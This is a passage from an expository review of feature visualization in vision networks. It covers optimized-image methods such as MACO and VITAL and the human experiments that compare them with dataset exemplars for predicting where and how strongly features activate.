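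The search produces noise because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that can all change at once. If changing any one value by 0.01 raises the feature's activation by only 0.0001, changing every value by that amount in its best direction raises it by about 15, although a person would see only a faint grain. Adding this grain raises the activation more than slowly drawing an ear does. *Feature Visualization* links such patterns to adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network give a wrong answer.

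The network's architecture also makes some patterns of noise more likely. When filters 3 pixels wide move 2 pixels at a time, some pixels lie under one filter position, others under two and others under four. Pixels under more positions tend to get larger gradients, so a regular grid appears in the image. *Feature Visualization* considers this an important part of the explanation but says the noise is not fully understood.

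Researchers first dealt with the noise by subtracting a penalty from the objective:

x* = argmax over x of a(x) − λR(x)

R is the regularizer, which is large for unnatural images, and λ sets its weight. A common choice is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a row of 224 pixels that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 has a total variation of 44.6, while a row with one sharp edge from black to white has only 1. A row that crosses 50 fine hairs, each 0.4 brighter than the gaps, has a total variation of 40, so this regularizer penalizes fur almost as much as noise. *SALVE* (2025) uses total variation for SAE features, together with a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations of the image.

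### Waves, shifts and variety

*Feature Visualization* made the noise grow more slowly instead of only penalizing it. We can write any image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that cross the image once to fine ones that alternate every pixel or two. This is the Fourier form of the image. The program optimizes one number z for each wave and multiplies it by a fixed scale w to get the wave's coefficient in the image. In photographs, a wave's strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency f, so a natural choice is w = 1/f. A plain gradient step then changes the wave's coefficient c by

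Δc = η w² ∂a/∂c

Given the same gradient, a wave with 50 cycles across the image changes 2,500 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle. Fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards it, so edges and hairs survive better than under a fixed penalty. The program also separates colours that usually vary together. Olah and colleagues weren't sure whether these methods change the final image or only produce it faster.

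They combined it with random transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 percent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped off the padding. The objective becomes the feature's average activation over transformations τ, E[a(τ(x))]. Shifting the image by one pixel inverts a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, so the pattern's gains and losses roughly cancel over many shifts, whereas the same shift hardly changes a curve 40 pixels long.

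A third addition deals with features that respond to several things. The program optimizes several images together and rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a table G, whose entry for channels i and j in one layer is

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) a_j(p)

where p runs over positions. An entry is large if both channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images, so it is highest when the tables differ most. With this term, one channel produced four kinds of curves, another several kinds of balls, and a third cats, foxes and cars.

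*Feature Visualization* warns that the term can add unrelated content, such as eyes, to make the images differ, and that it doesn't separate them into the categories a person would use, such as footballs and golf balls. Because G sums over all positions, the term also ignores most differences in layout. Dataset images have an advantage because they vary without such a term and can show weak responses as well as strong ones.

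### Fixing the strength of every wave

These methods worked on the networks of 2017 but much less well on larger ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) compared optimized images for the 1,000 class outputs of a vision transformer with ImageNet photographs. The optimized images had far more of their energy at high spatial frequencies (fine detail) than the photographs did. The researchers didn't see this in older networks.

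Their method, MACO, removes the program's control over the strength of the waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = argmax over φ of E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. MACO needs no penalty weight λ and only two transformations. The program adds noise and takes random crops of about a quarter of the image, which it resizes before giving them to the network.

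Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the overall contrast, because the sum of the squared magnitudes determines the sum of the squared pixel values. Even if a feature responds only to one small eye, the rest of the image can't stay blank. MACO therefore adds a transparency map, which averages the pixel gradients over the optimization and fades out areas where they were small. The map shows which parts of the synthetic image mattered to the optimization, so it can't show where the feature responds in a photograph.

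Making an optimized image more natural, so that people can read it, lowers the unit's activation well below the highest value the program could find. For one transformer, the complete method reached an average class output of 5.1, compared with 11.7 without the transparency map, the crops and the noise. The older Fourier method reached 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them.

Fel and colleagues also tested MACO with people. They recruited 191 participants online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Following Zimmermann and colleagues, they asked participants to choose which of two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a square, would activate a network unit more strongly. One group saw MACO images with transparency, another saw them without it, a third saw images made with the 2017 method, and a control group saw no images of what the unit detects. Each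 participant completed 57 trials, which covered 19 classes in each of three networks.

The group shown MACO images with transparency had about 2.0 times the control group's odds of a correct answer, meaning right answers per wrong answer. The group shown them without transparency had about 2.5 times the control group's odds. If the control group were right 70 percent of the time, the MACO groups would be right about 82 and 85 percent of the time. The two MACO groups didn't differ significantly. The older images gave no significant improvement over no pictures. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict.

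The units in this test stood for whole classes, such as peacock or hot dog. Someone who recognizes a peacock in the optimized image can choose the copy that shows more of the peacock, so the result mostly shows that people can recognize the objects in MACO images. It provides little evidence about features inside the network. None of the groups saw exemplars, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge had helped people more than optimized images in earlier research.

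*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make a single picture for several neurons by maximizing the sum of their activations. One very active neuron can make the sum high, so the picture may represent some neurons much better than others.

### Repetition, position and size

For a feature with an activation map, the researcher also has to choose which values to maximize. A channel objective maximizes the average over all positions, while a single-position objective maximizes the value at one position. *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its images.

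When the program maximizes a feature's average activation over the map, it tends to fill the image with copies of a pattern, because each copy raises the average. Suppose one drawn eye raises one cell of a 14 by 14 map to 8.0 and leaves the others at zero. The average is 8.0/196, or 0.04. With 49 eyes spread over the canvas, it is 2.0. The number and arrangement of the copies give no information about photographs. A viewer who sees rows of eyes can't tell whether the feature responds to a single eye or needs several together.

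When the objective is a feature's value at a single position, the gradient is zero for every pixel outside that position's receptive field. In a convolutional network, the pattern that activates the feature therefore lies within that field, at a place the researcher chose in advance. If the program optimizes waves instead of pixels, some texture also spreads over the rest of the canvas, because each wave crosses the whole image. In a vision transformer, the receptive field is usually the entire image, so the pattern may not be near the chosen patch. For an "Elsewhere" feature, which is active around an animal but not on it, the program could draw the animal anywhere except at the patch whose value it maximizes.

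Neither objective shows the natural size or setting of the content. An optimized wheel could belong to a toy or a lorry, and it may float among fragments of other wheels. The crops in MACO make size even harder to judge. Each crop is resized to the network's full input size, so a pattern that fills the input covers only about a quarter of the finished picture. A viewer still needs photographs to learn where and at what scale a feature responds in real scenes.

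### The argument from cause

Proponents value optimized images because, in the words of *Feature Visualization*, optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". *Curve Detectors* argues that, for one family of channels, optimized images and attribution together establish a causal link between curves and the channels' activity, since running the detector "in reverse" produces a curve.

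The nine exemplars of the feature discussed earlier fit "eye", "face" and "dog" equally well. Optimization can help distinguish these labels because it starts from noise, not from a photo of a dog. If only the eyes affect the feature's value, the gradient won't favor adding a muzzle. An optimized image showing eyes without a face would be good evidence for the label "eye".

If a face does appear, the evidence is weaker, because the face may add to the feature's value or may have come from the constraints on the optimization. The image also shows only one pattern that activates the feature, and others may work as well. If the network learned during training to combine eyes and fur into one quantity, optimization can't separate them, and the image will contain both.

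*Feature Visualization* describes a trade-off in how strongly to constrain an optimized image. Stronger constraints make the image look more like something in the real world, but also make it more likely to include things that often appear alongside what the feature detects and don't themselves activate it. Dataset photographs are the extreme case of strong constraints. The argument that optimized images show what causes a feature to activate is therefore weakest for the optimized images that people find easiest to read.

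The trade-off is sharpest for methods that rely on a trained image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) optimizes a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, so that the resulting picture activates the chosen neurons. The picture looks like a photograph, but if the best prompt mentions a dog's eyes, the generator will probably draw the rest of the face too, because it learned from pictures in which the two appear together. The viewer can't tell which parts were needed to activate the neuron. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that using a prompt also loses information, especially for units inside a network, since words may not capture what such a unit responds to. The paper proposes a method called EnergyDPS to avoid this loss, and notes that hand-designed regularizers can introduce biases too.

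Even a picture that isolates what activates the feature helps only if viewers draw the right conclusion from it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether viewers do, using partly covered photographs.

### Images that a network processes differently from photographs

The causal argument depends on the assumption that whatever activates a feature in a synthetic image also activates it in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged this assumption in three ways.

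First, they altered networks so that the optimized images changed while behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. They added components that are inactive on photographs but control the response to synthetic images. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its optimized image showed a doughnut. When they did this to every class unit of Inception-V1, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. With another technique, they gave all 512 units in a layer of a different network nearly the same optimized image, without loss of accuracy.

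This deliberate manipulation is a serious problem for an outside auditor who has to rely on a network somebody else built. For a researcher studying an ordinary network, it mainly proves that the pictures can fail to match the network's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such manipulation may rarely be plausible.

Their second test, which matters more for everyday use, used an unaltered Inception-V1. They gave the network optimized images for its class units and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two of different classes would score 0. For example, if the correlations for those pairs were 0.30 and 0.20, an optimized image with a correlation of 0.21 would score 0.1.

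In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to zero, meaning that activations for photographs of cats differed about as much from those for optimized images of cats as from those for photographs of pizza. The scores rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimized images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

I think that conclusion is too broad. Early layers respond to colours and fine texture, so nobody expects their optimized images to match photographs. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers should respond to parts such as paws. But the main test covered only class units in one network, with one method of optimizing images. An optimized image for a curve channel in an early layer passes through far fewer layers, and *Curve Detectors* had several other kinds of evidence for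 its interpretation.

The third challenge is a mathematical proof by Geirhos and colleagues that knowing a unit's highest and lowest values, and the images that produce them, can't guarantee a good prediction of its value for any other image. This holds even if the viewer knows that the unit is part of a trained neural network. Another unit always exists that has the same extremes but behaves very differently in between. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

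This is a worst-case result, and much the same reasoning applies to photographs, since nine exemplars and their values don't determine an arbitrary function either. It is a good reason to test any interpretation on new images, but not to prefer exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues give more moderate advice than their title suggests. They recommend using optimized images to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset samples and other methods.

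### Matching real activations instead of maximizing

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximizing activation. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs. For a channel inside the network, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

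For each channel, the program sorts the reference activations from low to high and averages them rank by rank. Each average becomes the target for the position with the same rank in the synthetic image. Suppose a map has four positions, the synthetic image's activations are 9, 8, 7 and 0, and the sorted reference averages are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The targets are then 6, 1, 0 and 0, and the average squared difference is 26.75. To reduce it, the program has to sharply weaken two of the three strong responses, which removes the extra copies that a channel objective would encourage. Sorting also discards the positions, so a VITAL image still doesn't show where the feature responds. Görgün and colleagues say that matching distributions loses local detail, and mention a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure.

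Patches that activate an ear channel may also contain grass, and plain matching would copy the grass. VITAL therefore uses a form of relevance propagation to multiply each activation by its relevance to the chosen channel before matching. This may remove the grass, but separating what activates the channel from what merely appears nearby then depends on the attribution method. A VITAL image is closer to a summary of the example patches than to an independent test of what they have in common.

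Görgün and colleagues tested 90 channels inside ResNet-50, comparing synthetic images with the 50 photographs that activated each channel most. On average, the synthetic image activated the channel more than the photograph did in about 56 percent of comparisons for VITAL, 31 percent for the 2017 Fourier method and 26 percent for MACO. These rates are surprisingly low, because the methods are designed to maximize activation and Geirhos and colleagues report that optimized images usually activate units much more than photographs do. Part of the reason may be that MACO optimizes enlarged crops, so its patterns are too small when the network processes the whole picture.

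The settings seem to matter for classes too. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognized the intended class in only 29 percent of the MACO images made from it. Fel and colleagues had shown MACO images made from a related network to six other classifiers, which recognized the class in 82 to 97 percent of them. Results for a rival method may therefore depend as much on how the researchers ran it as on the method itself.

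VITAL also did well in a three-part study with 58 people. In the first part, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well images fitted a given class name. In the second, they rated how well images for inner channels matched the crops that activated those channels most. VITAL received far more high ratings in both. But VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such crops, so the second part measures resemblance to the crops, not whether anyone understood the channel better.

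The third part is more convincing. Participants described an image in their own words without seeing a label, and a text model compared the description with the true class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for MACO or DeepInversion, a method that reconstructs typical class images from statistics stored in the network. But this part tested only classes, so it doesn't show that people can name inner channels from VITAL images.

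A second study, with 42 people, used the same kind of task as the MACO study. It included four class units and nine inner units of ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Class units | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100 | 95.24 |
| DeepInversion | 100 | Cannot show inner units |
| MACO | 92.86 | 88.89 |
| Fourier method of 2017 | 90.48 | 87.30 |

The figures for inner units are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 120, 112 and 110 were correct. VITAL would then lead MACO by eight answers across only nine units. Görgün and colleagues also don't mention a group that saw no pictures of the unit. In the pilot for the MACO study, such a group was right 83 percent of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then made the task harder by moving that square onto another object or another part of the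 same object. If the photographs in the VITAL study were as easy as those in the pilot, people could have answered most of these questions correctly without any picture of the unit.

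## Which pictures help people predict what activates a feature

The tests of MACO and VITAL compared synthetic images mostly with other synthetic images. A few years earlier, Borowski and colleagues had tested whether people learn more about a channel from optimized images than from photographs that strongly activate it. People did better with the photographs, which had been included as a simple baseline. A later study found the same in six more networks. Part of the photographs' lead may come from a loophole in the task, which Colin and colleagues measured in 2026.

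### Choosing between two photographs

In the forced-choice task, a participant sees two photographs, called query images, in the middle of the screen. One activates a channel strongly and the other activates it as little as possible. Nine reference images on the right activate the channel strongly, and nine on the left activate it very weakly. The participant picks the query image that belongs with the right-hand set and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the correct answer.

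The references are either photographs or optimized images, but the queries are always photographs. Borowski and colleagues made the optimized references with the 2017 method from *Feature Visualization*. They optimized the right-hand set to raise the channel's average activation and the left-hand set to lower it.

For the photographs, the researchers ranked the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set by the channel's average activation. The high query came from ranks 91 to 110 and the low query from the bottom 20. They measured activation before the network replaces negative values with zero, so the bottom images have the most negative averages. They chose extreme queries to make the task easy, because they wanted to know how well people could do at best.

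### Ten experts and 45 channels

The first experiment used InceptionV1, the network studied in most earlier work with optimized images. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks each judged 45 channels three times, once with exemplars, once with optimized images and once with no references. The queries for a channel differed each time.

Participants were right 92 ± 2 percent of the time with exemplars and 82 ± 4 percent with optimized images (margins are two standard errors). Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the queries alone provided little information. Optimized images therefore helped a great deal, but participants made less than half as many errors with exemplars. When they were right, they were also more confident with exemplars and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

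The optimized images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so weak activation can't explain why the optimized images did worse. The researchers also tried stopping the optimization once an image activated a channel as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly any recognizable content.

Publications often show hand-picked optimized images, so Borowski and colleagues checked whether activations are easier to predict for hand-picked channels. They tested 36 random channels and nine picked for being easy to interpret. The two groups did not differ significantly with exemplars (p = 0.59) or with optimized images (p = 0.18). They did differ when both kinds of reference were pooled (p = 0.035), so hand-picked channels may be a little easier. Exemplars helped people more than optimized images did for both groups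 of channels.

Individual channels varied widely around the average. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized images, compared with nine with exemplars. For another, the result was reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to say much about either one, but an optimized image may sometimes help when the exemplars are too varied for a viewer to find the common theme.

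Before the test, participants rated how well the optimized images for three hand-picked channels explained the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely, and their average was close to neutral. In interviews afterwards, some participants called the optimized images exhausting to interpret, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought.

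### One reference or nine

The second experiment tested 80 channels of the same network with 23 people, 10 experts and 13 non-experts. It varied the number of references and whether the weakly activating ones were shown. In the simplest version, participants saw only one strongly activating image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the versions with published figures.

| Experiment and references | Exemplars | Optimized images |
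|---|---|---|
| First: nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2 | 82 ± 4 |
| Second: nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3 | 72 ± 4 |
| Second: one strong | 73 ± 4 | 65 ± 5 |

The last figure for optimized images is 65 in the paper's abstract and 64 in its results section. People did better with exemplars in all four versions, including the one with nine strong references and no weak ones. Going from one strong image to the full set added 18 points for exemplars and 7 or 8 for optimized images. One reason may be that each new photograph shows the feature in a different scene, while optimized images of the same channel often vary less, even when the optimization includes a term that rewards variety.

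With the full set, optimized images scored ten points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while the score for exemplars barely changed. Expertise is an unlikely cause, because experts and lay people did about equally well in the second experiment (p = 0.44). The choice of channels may have mattered, since the second experiment sampled more of them and left out the hand-picked ones. The direction of the exemplars' lead is much more certain than its size, which was 10 points in the first experiment and 19 in the second with the full set.

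### Nine networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task online to test whether people understand the features of newer and larger networks better. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with 89 million. Two were vision transformers, and two had been trained on 400 million images with captions. For each network, they drew 84 units at random and collected 30 answers per unit from at least 63 people. Of the more than 130,000 responses they recorded, 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

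With exemplars, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. People did no better on any of the other eight networks than on InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old, and they did worse on the transformers and ConvNeXt.

Exemplars also helped more than optimized images in all seven convolutional networks, which extends the result of Borowski and colleagues to six more networks. The researchers did not make this comparison for the transformers because the available method for making optimized images added so much noise at each step that it amounted to a random search for activating patterns.

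One objection to the first study was that its settings for optimized images had been tuned on InceptionV1 and might suit other networks badly. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore chose the weight of the diversity term separately for each unit, searching for the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. This makes the networks easier to compare, but using the largest workable weight also makes the term more likely to add unrelated content, which may have made the images harder to read.

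The researchers also tested a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. This training should make optimized images less noisy, because fewer tiny pixel patterns can raise a unit's activation. The robust network's optimized images helped people significantly more than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but exemplars for the robust network were still far more helpful.

Participants were more confident with exemplars than with optimized images in every network. With exemplars, their confident answers were also right more often than their hesitant ones for almost all networks. This was true for at most two networks with optimized images, so people who have seen only optimized images have little reason to trust their confidence about what a channel means.

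### Queries from further down the ranking

In the main experiment, the high queries ranked just below the reference images among about 1.28 million training photographs. To see whether people understood the units more generally, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with the same references but less extreme queries, drawn from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations.

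Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with exemplars and almost to chance with optimized images. The researchers call the change in queries small, but about 12,800 training photographs lie above the 99th percentile, compared with fewer than 200 above a typical query in the main experiment. If a unit's activations were exponentially distributed, like the positive values of the curve channel described earlier, a query at the 99th percentile would activate it only about half as strongly as a typical query in the main experiment, and one at the 85th percentile about a fifth as strongly.

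The size of the drop had little to do with a unit's original score, so a unit that was easy with extreme queries was not reliably easy with the others. The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's ordinary behaviour.

The harder test would be unfair if moderately activating images showed something different from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that they don't, because the activations of 15 units form a single smooth hump, without a separate peak at the top. But a smooth distribution can still contain a mixture. A channel that responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots could have a single hump if dots usually activate it a little less than faces. Its nine references might then show only dogs, while a query from the 99th percentile shows dots. People would fail on that query even if they read the references correctly, because the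 references leave out the dots.

### Answering by elimination

A participant can solve the forced-choice task without knowing what the feature responds to. If all nine weakly activating references show corn and one query also shows corn, the participant can rule out that query and choose the other. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants described doing this, so the second experiment included versions without weakly activating references.

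Colin and colleagues measured how well people can do on the test by elimination alone. They used two of the nine networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the nine top exemplars with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs carry almost no information about what the feature responds to, so people should score 50 percent if the test measures understanding.

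Participants did better than 50 percent with both networks. For ResNet-50, 62 people were right in 60.0 percent of 2,480 trials (95 percent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). For ViT-B/32, 46 people were right in 53.6 percent of 1,840 trials (95 percent confidence interval 51.3 to 55.9). The effective guessing level is therefore above 50 percent and differs between networks.

Differences in baseline can change how networks rank. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 looked slightly easier to understand than ViT-B/32, with a score of 83 percent against 80 percent. The order reversed when Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's own baseline.

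| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with top exemplars | 83% | 80% |
| Correct with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23 | 26.4 |
| Share of baseline errors removed | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The paper gives the transformer's difference as 27 points, probably from unrounded scores. The last row corrects for the baseline in a different way, by showing the share of errors that top exemplars removed. For ResNet-50, people got 40 percent of trials wrong with mid-ranked images and 17 percent wrong with top exemplars, a 57.5 percent reduction. For the transformer, the error rate fell 26.4 points from 46.4 percent, a 56.9 percent reduction, so the two networks are nearly equal by this measure.

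Subtracting the baseline favours the transformer because its lower baseline leaves more room for improvement, so the reversal is weaker than it looks. Zimmermann and colleagues had also decided in advance to treat only differences of about 10 points or more between networks as practically relevant. The control experiment shows convincingly that raw scores can't rank networks this close together, but it doesn't establish that the transformer's units are easier to understand.

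The baselines are only estimates of how much people rely on elimination in the normal task. Someone who sees a clear theme in the top exemplars may not look at the weak references at all. Participants can also see a false pattern in the mid-ranked images and pick the wrong query because of it.

Participants who answer by elimination may still have learned something about the channel, as when they reject a query for the curve channel because its curve is turned the wrong way. But in the corn example, the participant has learned only one of the thousands of things that the channel doesn't respond to.

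### Does the lead of exemplars survive?

The control also casts doubt on the comparison between exemplars and optimized images, because participants saw weak references in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues and in all seven comparisons of the 2023 study. If elimination helped equally with both formats, it would raise both scores and exemplars would still score higher. But it may well help more with exemplars, because a weakly activating photograph of corn looks very much like a query that shows corn, while an optimized image that lowers the channel's activation may look like nothing in particular.

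Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs, so there is no measured baseline for optimized images. Suppose, unfavourably for exemplars, that elimination raises the baseline from 50 to 60 percent with photographs, as it did for ResNet-50, but leaves it at 50 percent with optimized images. In the first experiment, exemplars would then be 92 − 60 = 32 points above their baseline and optimized images 82 − 50 = 32 points above theirs, so exemplars would have no lead. In the second experiment, exemplars would be 31 points above their baseline and optimized images 22, a lead of 9 points for exemplars.

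When people saw one strongly activating image and no weak references, they scored 73 percent with an exemplar and 65 percent with an optimized image. They couldn't answer by elimination, so that loophole can't explain the exemplars' lead. The margins of error overlap slightly, but the same people took both tests, and exemplars also led with nine strong references and no weak ones.

Exemplars probably help people more in this task, but by less than the widest gaps suggest. Their lead grew from about 8 points with one strong reference to 19 with the full set. Elimination may explain some of that growth and the additional exemplars the rest, but the published figures don't separate the two.

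The drop with harder queries may also have occurred partly because elimination became harder. The low query was no longer among the weakest images in the dataset, so it resembled the weak references less. People also no longer had a clear match with the strong references.

### Photographs as a test of photographs

The second objection to the comparison is that the queries are photographs. An exemplar and a high query are close together in the same ranking, so they tend to share whatever usually appears with the feature, including the kind of scene. If a unit responds to feathers (an example from Zimmermann and colleagues), a participant who concludes from the exemplars that it responds to birds, or even to blue sky, will usually still pick the right query. An optimized image that shows only feathers gives the participant a more accurate idea of what activates the unit, but fewer clues for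 picking the right query.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that the purpose of explaining a network is to understand its behavior on natural images, so natural queries are the right test. They add that optimized images are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to, and that this precision, if real, should have helped people.

The first part of the reply is convincing for anyone who wants to predict activations on photographs like those in the dataset. If feathers nearly always appear with birds, "bird" is a good enough rule. The second part is less convincing, because the task rarely requires precision. A photograph of a feather boa on a chair would separate "feathers" from "birds", but queries from the two ends of the ranking will seldom include one. The experiments show that people can choose between two very different photographs without separating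 what activates a feature from what usually appears with it. This doesn't contradict the argument that optimized images are better for making that separation.

### Prediction by resemblance

On their project page, Borowski and colleagues describe the task as deciding which query is more similar to the images on the right. Participants reported comparing colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer. A person can do well by judging overall resemblance without being able to say what the feature is.

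Attempts to automate the task support this view. The 2023 study estimated that testing every unit of InceptionV1 with people would cost about $25,000, so researchers looked for a cheaper method. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used the human task to check an index computed by a program. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) then replaced the human participants in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. According to Colin and colleagues, the method uses a measure of how similar pairs of images look to people. Its scores correlate well with the human ones, and the visualizations published as *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* show that it also reproduces the human ranking of the networks.

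A similarity measure doesn't identify what a feature detects, yet its scores largely match people's on which units are easy. This makes it useful for screening thousands of units. It also means that a high score, from a person or a program, can reflect how much the top images look alike. Because the human scores were the standard, an automated score that matches them may also include the effect of elimination.

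### From channels to sparse features

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single channels or neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people understand individual neurons with how well they understand features from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. According to the later paper by Colin and colleagues, that study found that testing neurons can hide differences between networks, because some networks mix unrelated content in their neurons more than others.

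The results for channels don't settle whether exemplars beat optimized images for SAE features. A channel that responds to several different things can make either format confusing, because its nine exemplars may show two or three of them and its optimized images may blend them. If SAE features each respond to fewer things, both formats should become clearer, but not necessarily by the same amount.

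The task also needs changes for SAE features. If a channel is measured before its negative values become zero, its lowest values are meaningful because some images push it far down. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so thousands of photographs share the lowest value. Nine of them chosen at random would have nothing in common, which would make elimination much harder. But the left-hand set would then also tell people almost nothing, and some participants had found that set important.

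The MACO and VITAL studies didn't compare their optimized images with example photographs in this kind of task either. Their images did better than those from the 2017 method, but this doesn't show whether they help people predict activations as well as photographs do.

### Knowing what a feature prefers but not where it responds

In the forced-choice task, participants choose which of two whole images activates a feature more. They don't point to any part of either image, and the score used to rank the images is averaged over all positions, which discards location. A participant can therefore answer every question correctly and still be wrong about where in the image the feature is active or which pixels caused the response.

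For example, with the "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits, a participant who chooses the query with a rabbit answers correctly and will probably believe that the feature marks rabbits. This wrong belief about location doesn't lower their score.

Zimmermann and colleagues expected units to be easier to understand when their activation is concentrated in one spot, which they measured as the local contrast of each unit's activation map. The contrast had almost no relation to people's scores, with rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.14 across the convolutional networks. One possible reason is that people compared the images as wholes and didn't need to find the spot. They also had no help finding it, because both studies showed complete images without crops or heatmaps. The results therefore don't show whether either of those formats would have worked better. To test knowledge of location, researchers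 have to ask for it, for instance by having people click where they expect the feature to respond, as Colin and colleagues did.

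## Which pictures help people tell where a feature responds

Researchers have used three tasks to ask people where a feature responds. Participants have chosen between copies of a photograph with different parts covered, clicked on a photograph they hadn't seen before, and rated each region of a photograph. Only the experiments with covered photographs compared kinds of picture by showing them to different groups. In the main one, from 2021, people did slightly better with pictures of the feature than without any, but the kind of picture made almost no difference.

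### Two covers on one photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the 2021 experiment to test the claim that optimized images show people what causes a channel's response. They reasoned that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how hiding it changes the response. On each trial, participants saw a photograph that strongly activates a channel and two copies of it, each with a square covering a different part. They had to pick the copy that activates the channel more.

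The squares were 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40 percent of the image's width and 16 percent of its area, and had the average colour of the pixels they hid. A program tried every position and kept the two that left the channel's value highest and lowest. For a channel that responds to dogs' eyes, one copy would hide the eyes and the other might hide a corner of the lawn. The channel's value is its average over the whole activation map, so the test shows which part of the photograph causes the response, rather than where the map is high.

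The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. Each participant judged every channel once and saw only one kind of reference picture.

| Pictures of the channel | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| Nine exemplars | 66 to 67% |
| Five exemplars and four optimized images | 66 to 67% |
| Nine exemplars, blurred except for one square | 66 to 67% |

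The paper's abstract gives 68 percent for optimized images, but its results section gives 67 percent. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the authors, who served as experts. The scores in the table come from 50 online participants per group, all of whom passed five checks, including answering at least two of three very easy trials correctly.

All four groups with pictures did significantly better than the group without, but none of the four did significantly better than another. The experiment can rule out a large advantage for one format, but one could still be a few percentage points better than the others. Each group gave 900 answers, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 67 and 72 percent would require about 1,300 per group, even if all answers were independent.

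Exemplars had no lead over optimized images when people compared two parts of the same photograph, but they led by 19 points when people chose between two different photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task online, with 130 people per format, to check that crowd workers give sensible data. People were right 84 ± 3 percent of the time with exemplars and 65 ± 3 percent with optimized images.

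One likely reason is that both choices show the same scene, so people can't use the scene in an exemplar to pick the right answer, the way they can in the other task. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated task used channels from only one of the network's two branches. Still, a format that helps people predict which image activates a feature more strongly may not help them find the part of the image the feature responds to.

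### Guesses that need no pictures

People who saw no pictures of the channel were right 60 percent of the time, so the covered photographs contain clues. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how well some simple rules would do. Always picking the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63 ± 1 percent of the time. Another rule picks the copy whose square hides the region with less contrast, measured by the standard deviation of its pixels. A square over blue sky, for example, probably hides nothing important. This rule also scored 63 percent.

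People who saw pictures of the channel therefore scored only about four percentage points higher than a rule that ignores the channel. The object rule's 63 percent is the average score of three authors, who each marked which copy hid more of the main object. If their majority vote decides each trial instead, the rule scores 70 ± 2 percent, higher than any group of online participants. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who each answered alone. In 58 of the 180 trials, the authors couldn't agree on a clear main object, and the calculation used random choices.

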